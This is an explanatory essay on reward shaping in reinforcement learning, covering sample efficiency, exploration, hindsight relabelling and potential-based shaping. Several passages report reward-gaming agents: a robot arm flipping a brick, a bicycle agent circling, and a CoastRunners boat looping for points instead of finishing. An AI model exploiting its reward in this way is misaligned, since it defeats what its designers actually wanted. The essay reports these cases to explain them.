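# Reward shaping in deep reinforcement learning: does it hide weak sample efficiency, and how can progress be judged fairly?

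## What is reward shaping, and what is it said to hide?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. In reward shaping, the designer adds terms to that score so that the program earns credit for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Some hard tasks can be learned only with this help. But the added terms reflect the designer's knowledge of the task, and critics object that published learning speeds therefore depend on that knowledge as well as on the algorithm. Whether they are right depends largely on what each paper claims.

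### Learning from reward

The problem is usually described, as in *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), in terms of an agent, which is the program that learns, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, without ever being shown the right one. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. One such step is a sample.

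The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which gives a probability for every action in every state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the 150th step adds only about 0.22 to the return from the start, so an agent that can finish sooner does better.

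In a small problem, the agent can keep a table of the return it expects from each action in each state. A robot arm or a screen full of pixels has far too many states for a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network of many layers, which takes the state as input and outputs an action or an estimate of the return. The network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, but it still learns what counts as good behaviour from the reward.

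### Two rewards for stacking a brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) sets a simulated robot arm the task of picking up one toy brick and stacking it on another. The state consists of the angles and velocities of the arm's six joints and three fingers, plus the positions and orientations of the two bricks. An action sets nine velocities. Each attempt lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

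The obvious reward is 1 when the bricks are in a stack and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, because almost every step returns zero. The alternative is a dense reward, which gives the agent something to go on at most steps. Popov and colleagues built one out of the stages of the task:

| Situation | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the first brick | 0 | rises from 0 to 0.125 |
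| Fingers at the brick | 0 | 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brick in hand, approaching the second brick | 0 | rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 | 1 |

Ten agents trained under each condition. With the sparse reward, they made no progress on the full task. With an added reward for grasping, they learned to grasp, but slowly. A further reward for reaching the brick helped them learn to grasp faster, but they did not get past grasping. Only the complete set of rewards led to stacking.

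Dense rewards can be much simpler than this one. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) lists a sparse and a dense reward for a set of block-moving tasks. The sparse reward is 1 if the block ends up within 0.05 units of its target, and the dense reward is the block's starting distance from the target minus its current distance.

A reward can be dense without being shaped, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A video game that awards points every few seconds has a fairly dense reward, but if the aim is to score points, that reward is not shaped. The criticism depends on whether the designer has added guidance to the bare task reward, which encodes only success at the task.

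### What counts as learning fast

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines an algorithm's sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a given score on a given task. If one algorithm needs 5 million samples to stack bricks in 80% of attempts and another needs 10 million, the second is half as sample-efficient.

Dorner prefers to fix the score and compare the number of samples needed to reach it, rather than fix the number of samples and compare scores, because the results are easier to interpret. A doubling in samples has a clear meaning, but twice the points in a game may not mean twice the skill in any useful sense, and the last few points may be much harder to get than the first few.

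Dorner's definition has three inputs, which don't include the training reward. This omission is harmless when everyone trains on the same reward, but for the brick-stacking arm, the reward determined whether the agent learned at all. S for that task depends on both the algorithm and the reward, so a value of S means little without knowing which reward was used.

The score in the definition also has to be measured separately from the training reward. An agent trained on the dense reward above can earn a fairly high return just by holding a brick in the air for seven seconds. Comparing it with an agent trained on the sparse reward requires counting stacked bricks for both.

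In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) drew this distinction clearly. They borrowed it from evolution, where fitness is what ultimately counts but an animal learns from hunger, thirst and pleasure. In their terms, a fitness function scores the agent's whole history, and the agent learns from a separate reward function. The fitness function corresponds to what engineers would call the task metric, the measure people use to judge the trained agent.

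One experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how much a useful reward function can differ from the measure of fitness. An agent lives for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking does not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the fitness that each produced. Many beat the best reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. Fitness was highest when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being hungry alone. When the reward made relief from thirst too attractive, the agent did not eat often enough.

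Training an agent on one reward and scoring it on a different metric is legitimate, and may improve its score. But in this experiment somebody had to find out that thirst mattered, and how much, and the winning agent's learning curve does not include that work.

### Irpan's complaint

The best-known case against deep reinforcement learning is *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, an essay by Alex Irpan (2018), a robotics researcher at Google. Two of its complaints matter here.

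The first was that learning took far too many samples. Irpan's example was Rainbow, an agent by Hessel and colleagues that combined six improvements to an earlier game-playing algorithm called DQN. Researchers tested such agents on 57 Atari games and scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and a human expert was 100%. From the chart in the Rainbow paper, Irpan estimated that the agent's median score across the games passed 100% at about 18 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 83 hours of play, for games that most people pick up in minutes. This was still a good result, since the previous best method had needed 70 million frames and the 2015 version of DQN had not reached 100% after 200 million.

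Those numbers are now out of date. The retuned version of Rainbow in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reached a median of about 206% on 53 of the games after 10 million frames.

Irpan's second complaint was that a sparse reward often gives the agent too little to learn from, so the researcher adds terms and adjusts coefficients until the right behaviour appears. Sometimes, Irpan wrote, the agent collects the reward without doing the task. One example was a reward function from Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking paper. Irpan did not know how much time had gone into designing it but guessed "a lot" from the number of terms. Popov and colleagues themselves warned that a suitable reward for a task of this kind "may require considerable effort and experimentation".

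The complaints about sample efficiency and about rewards rest on different evidence. The Atari figure does not involve shaping, because the game supplies the score and everyone trains on it. Irpan praised the benchmark for that reason. The examples of trouble with rewards came mostly from robotics. Irpan came close to connecting the two complaints in a remark that demonstrations of trained agents "hide all the blood, sweat, and tears that go into creating them", but did not argue that shaping makes algorithms look more sample-efficient than they are.

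If learning is slow even with a fairly generous reward like a game score, and robotics researchers get tolerable speeds only after tuning the reward by hand, then some of the speed they report comes from the tuning. This inference seems plausible only to the extent that someone measures the tuning's contribution, and the essay contains no such measurement.

### Two kinds of claim

Reward shaping has very different implications for a claim that a task can be solved than for a claim that a paper's algorithm learns faster than others.

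Reward shaping hardly matters for the first claim. Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking agents succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions, so they can stack bricks, whatever reward they trained on. Someone who wants to repeat the result on a new task will still care how much work it took to design the reward.

For the second claim, S is the result, and designers often write shaped rewards to lower it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes the human-designed dense rewards in its robot-arm experiments as "specifically designed to accelerate the sample efficiency of RL algorithms". These rewards use information about the task that the agent cannot observe, and the paper notes that they may lead to a worse final policy.

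*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation and compares two rewards. Both give 100 for reaching the target. The dense reward also gives feedback on the direction and size of each move, while the alternative gives −1 for every step, whatever the agent does. Without the feedback, the agent learned more slowly but performed just as well by the end of training. In this experiment, shaping changed how many samples the agent needed, but not whether it could solve the task.

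The brick-stacking paper makes both kinds of claim and handles the second with some care. To show that their changes to the algorithm saved samples, Popov and colleagues used two easier tasks, grasping a brick and stacking one already in the hand, with an unshaped reward of 1 or 0. After a million samples, the standard algorithm had made no visible progress on stacking from the hand. A version that updated its networks 40 times per sample instead of once produced its first successful policies after about 200,000 samples. Shaping cannot explain that difference because neither version used it. However, their headline figure of under 10 million samples for the full task reflects both the algorithm and the designers' help.

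### What hiding would mean

The accusation can be tested by training the same algorithm twice, once on the shaped reward and once on the bare one, with everything else unchanged, and scoring both runs on the task metric. Each run gives a value of S for the same score, and the ratio of the two values measures how much the shaping sped up learning. In an invented example, an algorithm that needs 2 million samples with shaping and 40 million without has a ratio of 20. Reporting only the 2 million as what the algorithm needs for the task would hide that twentyfold gap.

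Shaping hides weak sample efficiency in this sense only if the gap is large and goes unreported. Popov and colleagues found a very large gap, since agents trained on the bare reward never learned the full task, but they reported it by plotting the failed runs next to the successful ones. A paper without a paired run is not necessarily hiding anything, because the gap might be small, but measuring it requires doing the extra training.

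Often the run without shaping never reaches the target score, in which case we know only a lower bound on the ratio of samples needed. If the researchers stop that run at 50 million samples and the shaped run needed 2 million, the gap is more than 25-fold. Irpan trained ten agents with identical settings on a very simple balancing task, and three of them failed, so a twofold gap between two single runs could easily be luck.

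The measured benefit of reward shaping can depend on how agents are scored. *Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm on four tasks, one of which was to lay a small box on top of a larger one, and changed only the reward between paired runs. The dense reward rose through approach, grasp, lift and transport to a maximum at success. The sparse reward was 1 for success at the final step and 0 otherwise. After 3 million samples, the agents trained on the dense reward had learned to reach the target object in all four tasks, while those trained on the sparse reward had not learned to do so in any. The gap is therefore large when agents are scored on reaching the object, but there is no gap when they are scored on completing the task, because neither agent succeeded once in 128 trials on any task.

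Shaping may be unable to hide weak sample efficiency when a task is hard enough. *BuilderBench* (2025), a set of block-building tasks, gave six algorithms a dense reward based on how far the blocks were from their target positions, and it still names sample inefficiency and exploration as the main bottleneck.

A defender of shaped rewards might object, with some reason, that the paired run is unfair. Without guidance, the algorithm uses most of its samples to find the first success by chance, so the count is a poor measure of how well it learns once it has something to learn from. If two algorithms train on the same shaped reward and one needs half the samples, it did learn faster from that reward. But this doesn't show that it would also be faster on the bare reward, or that its S is the number of samples the task would take for someone who has not yet designed a reward.

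## Why is the bare task reward hard to learn from, and what does shaping add?

An agent that trains on a sparse reward has to reach the reward at least once before it has anything to learn from, which is the problem of exploration. It then has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the reward, which is the problem of credit assignment. Shaping can ease both problems because the designer already knows something about where the reward is and how to get there.

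### A lock with twenty choices

For example, an agent might have to open a lock by making 20 correct choices in a row, each between two buttons. Any error resets the lock and ends the episode (one attempt at the task). The agent can see how many correct choices it has made so far. The bare task reward is 1 when the lock opens and 0 otherwise.

An agent that presses buttons at random opens the lock about once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) episodes. Half of the episodes end at the first press and the average length is about two presses, so the first success takes about 2.1 million samples on average. Until then every reward is zero, so the rewards don't indicate which button is better.

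Now suppose that each correct choice earns a reward. An agent that remembers its mistakes makes at most one per position, so it opens the lock within 21 episodes, and on average in 11, or about 125 samples. An agent that has to make every mistake twice still finishes within 41 episodes. Opening the lock with only the bare task reward takes about 17,000 times as many samples as the first agent needs, and this ratio grows quickly with the length of the lock. With 30 choices, random play succeeds about once in a billion episodes, while the first agent needs 16 on average with the shaped reward.

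Learning can remain slow even after a lucky first success. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state (the return the agent can expect from there) using their estimate for the next state. In the simplest version, opening the lock for the first time raises only the estimate for the 20th press. To raise the estimate for the 19th, the agent has to get that far again by chance, and so on back to the first press. Together, these repeats take about as many episodes as the first success did. Algorithms that store old samples and train on them repeatedly need fewer.

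Credit assignment gets harder as tasks get longer. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) note that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards matter. A task ten times as long may need a hundred times the samples. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had episodes of about 20,000 steps.

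*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises work by Laud and DeJong (2003), who described shaping as shortening the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. In the lock, the bare reward comes 20 decisions after the first press, while the shaped reward comes immediately. Laud and DeJong showed that when this horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task.

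### Searching without hints

The million episodes are partly due to random play. A common remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for states that the agent has seldom visited. A typical bonus is α/√N, where N is the number of visits so far and α sets its size, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth of what the first one did. In the lock, the agent reaches position 7 less often than position 6, so the bonus draws it deeper without anyone having to decide that getting deeper is good.

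*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyzes a similar problem, in which the agent moves along a chain of states. When both of the chain's length parameters are 20, the expected cost is at least 1,048,575 for the bare reward and 840 for the bare reward plus an exploration bonus. A shaping reward that becomes informative only after the first success still leaves a cost of at least 524,288 by itself, because it does not help the agent reach that success. Adding the bonus lowers the cost to at most 42, because the bonus handles exploration and the shaping handles credit assignment.

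But the bonus works only because the lock has so few states. Suppose instead that the lock accepts any 20 choices before it either opens or stays shut. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and no half-finished sequence looks more promising than another. A bonus can stop the agent from repeating sequences it has already tried, which cuts the expected number of attempts to about 524,000. Without outside information, no method can do better. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that, in the worst case, even the best all-purpose exploration strategy has to visit every state at least once.

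Hindsight relabelling instead lets the agent learn from failures. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the agent a goal as part of its input. After each episode, their algorithm stores the samples once with the original goal and again with a goal the agent reached, and recomputes the rewards to match. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The player can still learn from the shot, because it would have scored if the net had been further to the right. As the network gets better at reaching goals it first reached by accident, it also gets better at reaching others.

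Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on strings of bits. The agent flips one bit at a time and receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target. The algorithm DQN solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 bits with relabelling. A 50-bit string has about 10¹⁵ possible states. An exploration bonus would help little on the longer strings, because there are far too many states to visit.

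They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of the tasks. The researchers tuned an exploration bonus over 11 sizes and four levels of detail, but it produced some progress on sliding only. With relabelling, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly.

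Relabelling needs less knowledge of the task than a shaped reward, but the designer must still be able to describe success as a goal and compute the reward for any other goal the agent happens to reach. On the lock that gives no feedback until the 20th choice, relabelling would teach the agent to enter any sequence on request, but nobody knows which sequence to request. The robot experiment also relied on starting half of the training episodes for picking up the box with the box already in the gripper, because no policy had trained successfully otherwise. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could drop these starts if some of the targets were on the table.

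The method also needs tuning. In *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, Vazaios et al. (2025) combined relabelling with AlphaZero, an algorithm that plans by searching ahead, and tested the combination on 50-bit strings among other tasks. The agent struggled to learn with too few relabelled samples and became unstable with too many.

A shaped reward is not always the easier option, either. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried several simple rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. The arm failed all three tasks with every one of these rewards, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, apparently because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward. They concluded that writing a good enough shaped reward for these tasks would require a lot of knowledge about each one, and might be little easier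 than writing the policy itself.

### How a rough answer narrows the search

Practitioners mostly rely on shaped rewards, which theorists have studied less than exploration bonuses. Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why shaping works in practice. Earlier theory on shaping had concentrated on which shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged, but a term can meet that condition without speeding up learning.

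Their analysis applies to problems small enough for a table. The designer supplies a function Ṽ, a rough estimate of the true value V\*, where V\*(s) is the return that the best policy earns from state s onwards. A factor β limits the error:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

With β = 1.5, an estimate of 0.4 means the true value is between 0.4 and 0.6. The proof needs only the upper limit.

Gupta and colleagues start from an existing algorithm called UCBVI. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, adds a bonus for rarely tried ones, and plans as though the bonus were real reward. Unexplored regions therefore look attractive until the agent has visited them. Gupta and colleagues use Ṽ to change both the size of the bonus and the values the algorithm computes.

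UCBVI's usual bonus is proportional to H/√N, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The factor H is there because, with rewards of at most 1 per step, the return from an unfamiliar state could be as high as H. But if an episode lasts 100 steps and no state is worth more than 1, the bonus is far too large, and the agent wastes many visits before the bonus shrinks. The shaped version replaces H with a quantity based on βṼ, so the bonus starts smaller in states that the designer expects to have low value.

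The other change, clipping, caps the value the algorithm computes for a state s at βṼ(s). For example, if the best route at a fork in a maze goes left and is worth 0.8, and Ṽ for the first state on the right is 0.4, then β = 1.5 caps the value on the right at 0.6. After a few visits the agent stops turning right, and it never has to explore what lies beyond. With β = 2.5 the cap would be 1.0, so clipping could not rule out the right-hand side.

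States that the agent can reach only through such ruled-out actions drop out of the search. Gupta and colleagues call what is left the "effective state space". Their main result concerns regret, which is the total shortfall over T episodes between the return of the best policy and the returns of the policies that the agent actually followed. In its informal version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

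Regret(T) = O( B log(T/δ) + Regret-UCBVI(S_remain, A, T) )

Here S_remain is the set of states that cannot be ruled out using Ṽ, A is the set of actions, and B depends on the task and the quality of Ṽ but not on T. The first term bounds the regret from learning which regions to ignore, and grows only with the logarithm of T. The second is the regret bound for ordinary UCBVI on a task containing only the remaining states, and grows with √T.

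The formal theorem gives an upper limit on regret whose leading term grows with the square root of the number of remaining states. Ruling out half a maze therefore cuts that term by about 30%, while ruling out 99% of a large state space cuts it by 90%. Reducing this limit does not prove that the agent will learn faster on a given task, so the experiments are needed to test that.

Gupta and colleagues compared ordinary UCBVI with versions that used bonus scaling, clipping or both on three mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The mazes were an open grid of size 8, a 10 × 10 corridor, and a 10 × 20 double corridor in which the agent starts in the middle and one side is irrelevant. Averaged over three runs, the version with both changes had the lowest regret in every maze. Clipping alone usually came second, ahead of bonus scaling alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come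 from clipping, which rules out states.

The gain was much larger in the double corridor than in the single one, where there is little to rule out. Shaping also tolerated some error in the estimate. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results, and learning suffered only when β was very large. When the researchers added random noise to Ṽ in the corridor, performance fell as the noise increased but remained better than without shaping.

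They also compared their method with the usual practice of adding Ṽ directly to the reward. When Ṽ was misleading, the agent that received it as a permanent reward got stuck, while the agent that received it as a shrinking bonus reached the goal.

However, Gupta and colleagues derived the estimates in these experiments from the true value of every state, multiplying each value by a random factor that put it up to 90% off in the loosest setting. With the exact values and a map of the maze, an agent would have nothing left to learn because it could step to the best neighbouring state. The experiments show that noisy estimates made from the solution speed up learning, but not how good an estimate a designer could write without the solution. Gupta and colleagues suggest distance to the goal or values learned in a simulator as candidates. Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes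 to Shape Online RL*, examines whether an algorithm could learn the estimate.

There is even less evidence for neural networks. In one test, learning was considerably slower when a network's prediction error replaced exact visit counts.

Gupta and colleagues state that shaping cannot improve on UCBVI's regret bounds unless it contains information about the best policy or its values. This supports one of the critics' points, that when shaping saves samples by ruling out states, the saving comes from information the designer put in. A different algorithm given the same information might save as many samples.

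### Looking fewer steps ahead

Cheng and colleagues use a similar estimate to shorten the horizon. They call it a heuristic, h(s), and a number λ between 0 and 1 controls how much the agent relies on it. The agent trains on a changed reward and a lower discount factor:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

where s′ is the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes of the action. With λ = 1 this is the original task. With λ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward and the heuristic value of the next state. In between, the heuristic stands in for part of the distant future. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away normally counts for about 0.37 of its size. With λ = 0.95 it counts for about 0.002, and the agent has a much shorter problem to solve.

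The drawback is bias, because the agent now partly pursues the heuristic. If the heuristic is within ε of the true values, up to a constant, the loss from this bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, that is about 35ε at λ = 0.95 and about 2,550ε at λ = 0.5. The method therefore raises λ towards 1 during training, so that the agent eventually learns the original task.

A heuristic can be crude and still be usable, as long as it ranks states in roughly the right order. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues used the average returns of a random policy as the heuristic, and the agent found the best policy even with λ at 0.5. The returns of a short-sighted policy made a worse heuristic, although that policy earned more than the random one from the starting state.

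The researchers' main test of a hand-written heuristic used a simulated arm that receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a target. The heuristic was based on the distance between the arm's tip and the target. The learning algorithm SAC struggled both by itself and with potential-based shaping, which adds the change in the heuristic to the reward and leaves the discount factor unchanged. When the researchers also shortened the horizon by lowering the discount factor, SAC reached the best performance much faster. They ran each method 30 times, after tuning SAC and then the schedule for λ.

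Here the same knowledge about the task helped a lot in one form and hardly at all in another. Cheng and colleagues explain that a potential-based reward leaves the algorithm's horizon as long as before, so the algorithm does not exploit the shortcut. The change in reward scale may also have hurt SAC's performance. A failed run with a shaped reward is therefore weak evidence that the designer's knowledge was useless.

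In four other tasks, the heuristic came from data from earlier SAC agents. Learning was again faster, though only slightly in one task. The comparison starts with those data already collected, so a count of the samples needed to learn a task from scratch would also have to include the ones the earlier agents used.

### Is prior knowledge a fault?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise designers to reward the result they want rather than a way of getting it. A chess program should earn reward only for winning, because if it also earned reward for taking pieces, it might learn to take them and lose the game.

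Sutton and Barto object mainly to putting prior knowledge in the reward, and recommend putting it in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates instead. In small problems the two approaches can be equivalent. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), when the agent keeps its values in a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the table at the designer's estimates. Moving the knowledge out of the reward therefore does little to help judge sample efficiency. An agent that starts with good value estimates has had help too, so comparing its sample count with that of an agent that started from zero is no fairer than making the same comparison for an agent with a shaped reward.

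The textbook also gives an example that goes against its own advice. Researchers trained a simulated glider to gain height from rising air. With a reward at the end of each flight for the height gained, it failed to learn in episodes of realistic length. It learned best with a reward at every step for the speed and acceleration of the rising air.

Defenders of supplied knowledge can also point out that people never start from nothing. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps. They first used a simple game in which a robot climbs past obstacles to reach a princess. Forty people, given no instructions, finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version with the same structure but unfamiliar textures, and needed two minutes and about 6,500 presses.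 A reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus needed about 4 million actions for either version.

For the main experiment, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door. They made versions that each hid a different kind of visual knowledge, and recruited 120 new players for each version. The layout, the reward and the shortest route stayed the same.

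| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces the player can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Surfaces are hidden, and similar ones no longer look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
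| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual knowledge about objects is useless | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay for finishing. The 20-minute figure may well understate the difficulty, since the people who quit were probably among the slower players.

Confusing visuals might slow any player, with or without prior knowledge. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained the curiosity-driven agent on modified versions of the smaller game, because the larger one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects meant, where they were or what the agent could do with them made no significant difference. When similar things stopped looking alike, the agent needed nearly twice as many actions. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats similar patches of an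 image in similar ways, so even an agent that supposedly starts from nothing had some knowledge built in.

Given these results, it is unfair to compare a person's first minutes at a game with an agent's whole training, as Irpan did with Atari. But they do not show how much of the gap is due to prior knowledge. In the smaller game, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did with the original textures, and still about 600 times as many with the unfamiliar ones. Prior knowledge must also explain some of the remaining gap, because the players still understood gravity and arrow keys. No agent played the larger game, so there is no agent result to compare with the 20 minutes.

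Prior knowledge can also mislead. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a visible princess and several hidden rewards. Thirty people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

People's knowledge is more general than most shaped rewards. The players had learned about ladders, keys and falling before they saw this game, and they could use that knowledge in the next one. A reward for lifting a brick 3 cm off the table is useful for little except picking up bricks, so the designer has to write a new reward for each new task. A person who learns one game in two minutes will probably learn a similar game about as quickly, but we can't assume the same of an agent whose speed depended on a reward written for one task.

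## Can a reward be shaped without changing the task?

A shaped reward can lead an agent to do something other than its task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

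Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of states. Each move subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forwards then adds 2 and a move back subtracts 1, so the pair adds 1. An agent that does not discount later rewards therefore always gains by going back and forth once more before it finishes, however large the reward at the goal.

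Popov and colleagues had similar trouble with their brick-stacking arm. In one version of the reward, they measured the grasp from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) write in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is high when the brick is upside down. In another version, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the reward for grasping before it earned the reward for stacking.

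A third well-known case is less clearly about shaping. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players without having to finish the race.

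The points for targets were the game's own score, although Krakovna and colleagues call them a shaping reward. The researchers who trained the agent had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. A safe shaping method would not have helped, because such methods preserve the best policy for the original reward, and the best policy for this score may well be to circle rather than finish.

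### Scoring states instead of moves

Klassen's slides take their title from the paper in which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a remedy, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

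where γ is the agent's own discount factor. In the row of states, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 to a move forwards when γ is 1, but they now take 3 from a move back. Going back and forth costs 2 in total, exactly as it did without shaping.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

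(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Only the two ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term depends only on where the agent started, so shaping changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

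An example task has three states: a start A, a middle state B and a goal G that ends the episode. Reaching G earns 1, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The potentials are 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for G. With shaping, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34, moving back earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.42, and moving from B to G earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The third column of the table below is for an agent that instead gets a fixed bonus of 0.4 for every move towards the goal and no penalty for moving away.

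| Route | Return with bare reward | Return with fixed bonus | Return with potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, G | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.70 |
| A, B, A, B, G | 0.73 | 1.74 | 0.53 |
| Back and forth between A and B for ever | 0 | 2.11 | −0.20 |

The fixed bonus reverses the order of the three routes, so the agent does best by never finishing. The potential lowers every return by 0.2, which is the potential of A.

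The discount factor in F is easy to forget. Without it, the agent would gain 0.4 by moving from A to B and lose 0.4 by moving back one step later, a loss it discounts to 0.36. Each round trip would then give a net gain of 0.04, and with large enough potentials, circling would again be better than finishing.

Ng, Harada and Russell's proof works with Q-values. Q\*(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy afterwards. It satisfies the equation

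Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

where E averages over the possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + F + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the same equation with r + F as the reward, so Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) must be the Q-value in the shaped task. Subtracting Φ(s) shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions does not change. The identity also holds for the Q-values of any other policy, so a policy that is close to the best in one task is equally close in the other.

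They also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about how the task works, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive factor. If γ is 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state where rewards stop, and that this state have zero potential.

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested choosing one that approximates V\*, the return of the best policy from each state. One of their tests was a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a state eight squares away had a potential of −10. Potentials like this reduced learning time substantially, but they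 are also rough solutions to the task.

### What happens when an episode stops

In practice, training episodes are finite, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't always vanish. It depends on the agent's final state, and therefore on its actions.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with a potential of zero, entering the first gives a shaped reward of 100 + 10γ, and entering the second gives 1,000γ. If γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), the agent learns to prefer the state that earns nothing.

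Time limits can cause the same problem. Suppose the designer of the three-state task raises the potential of B to 5 and stops each episode after 15 steps. An agent that goes back and forth between A and B is at B when time runs out, so its shaped return is 0.9¹⁵ × 5 − 0.2, or about 0.83. This is more than the 0.70 it would still earn by going straight to the goal.

Grześ sets the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when a time limit ends it. The same state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. The agent then loses at the end whatever it gained from rising potentials along the way. In the example, going back and forth would earn −0.20. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last move, but this moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can also have different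 potentials.

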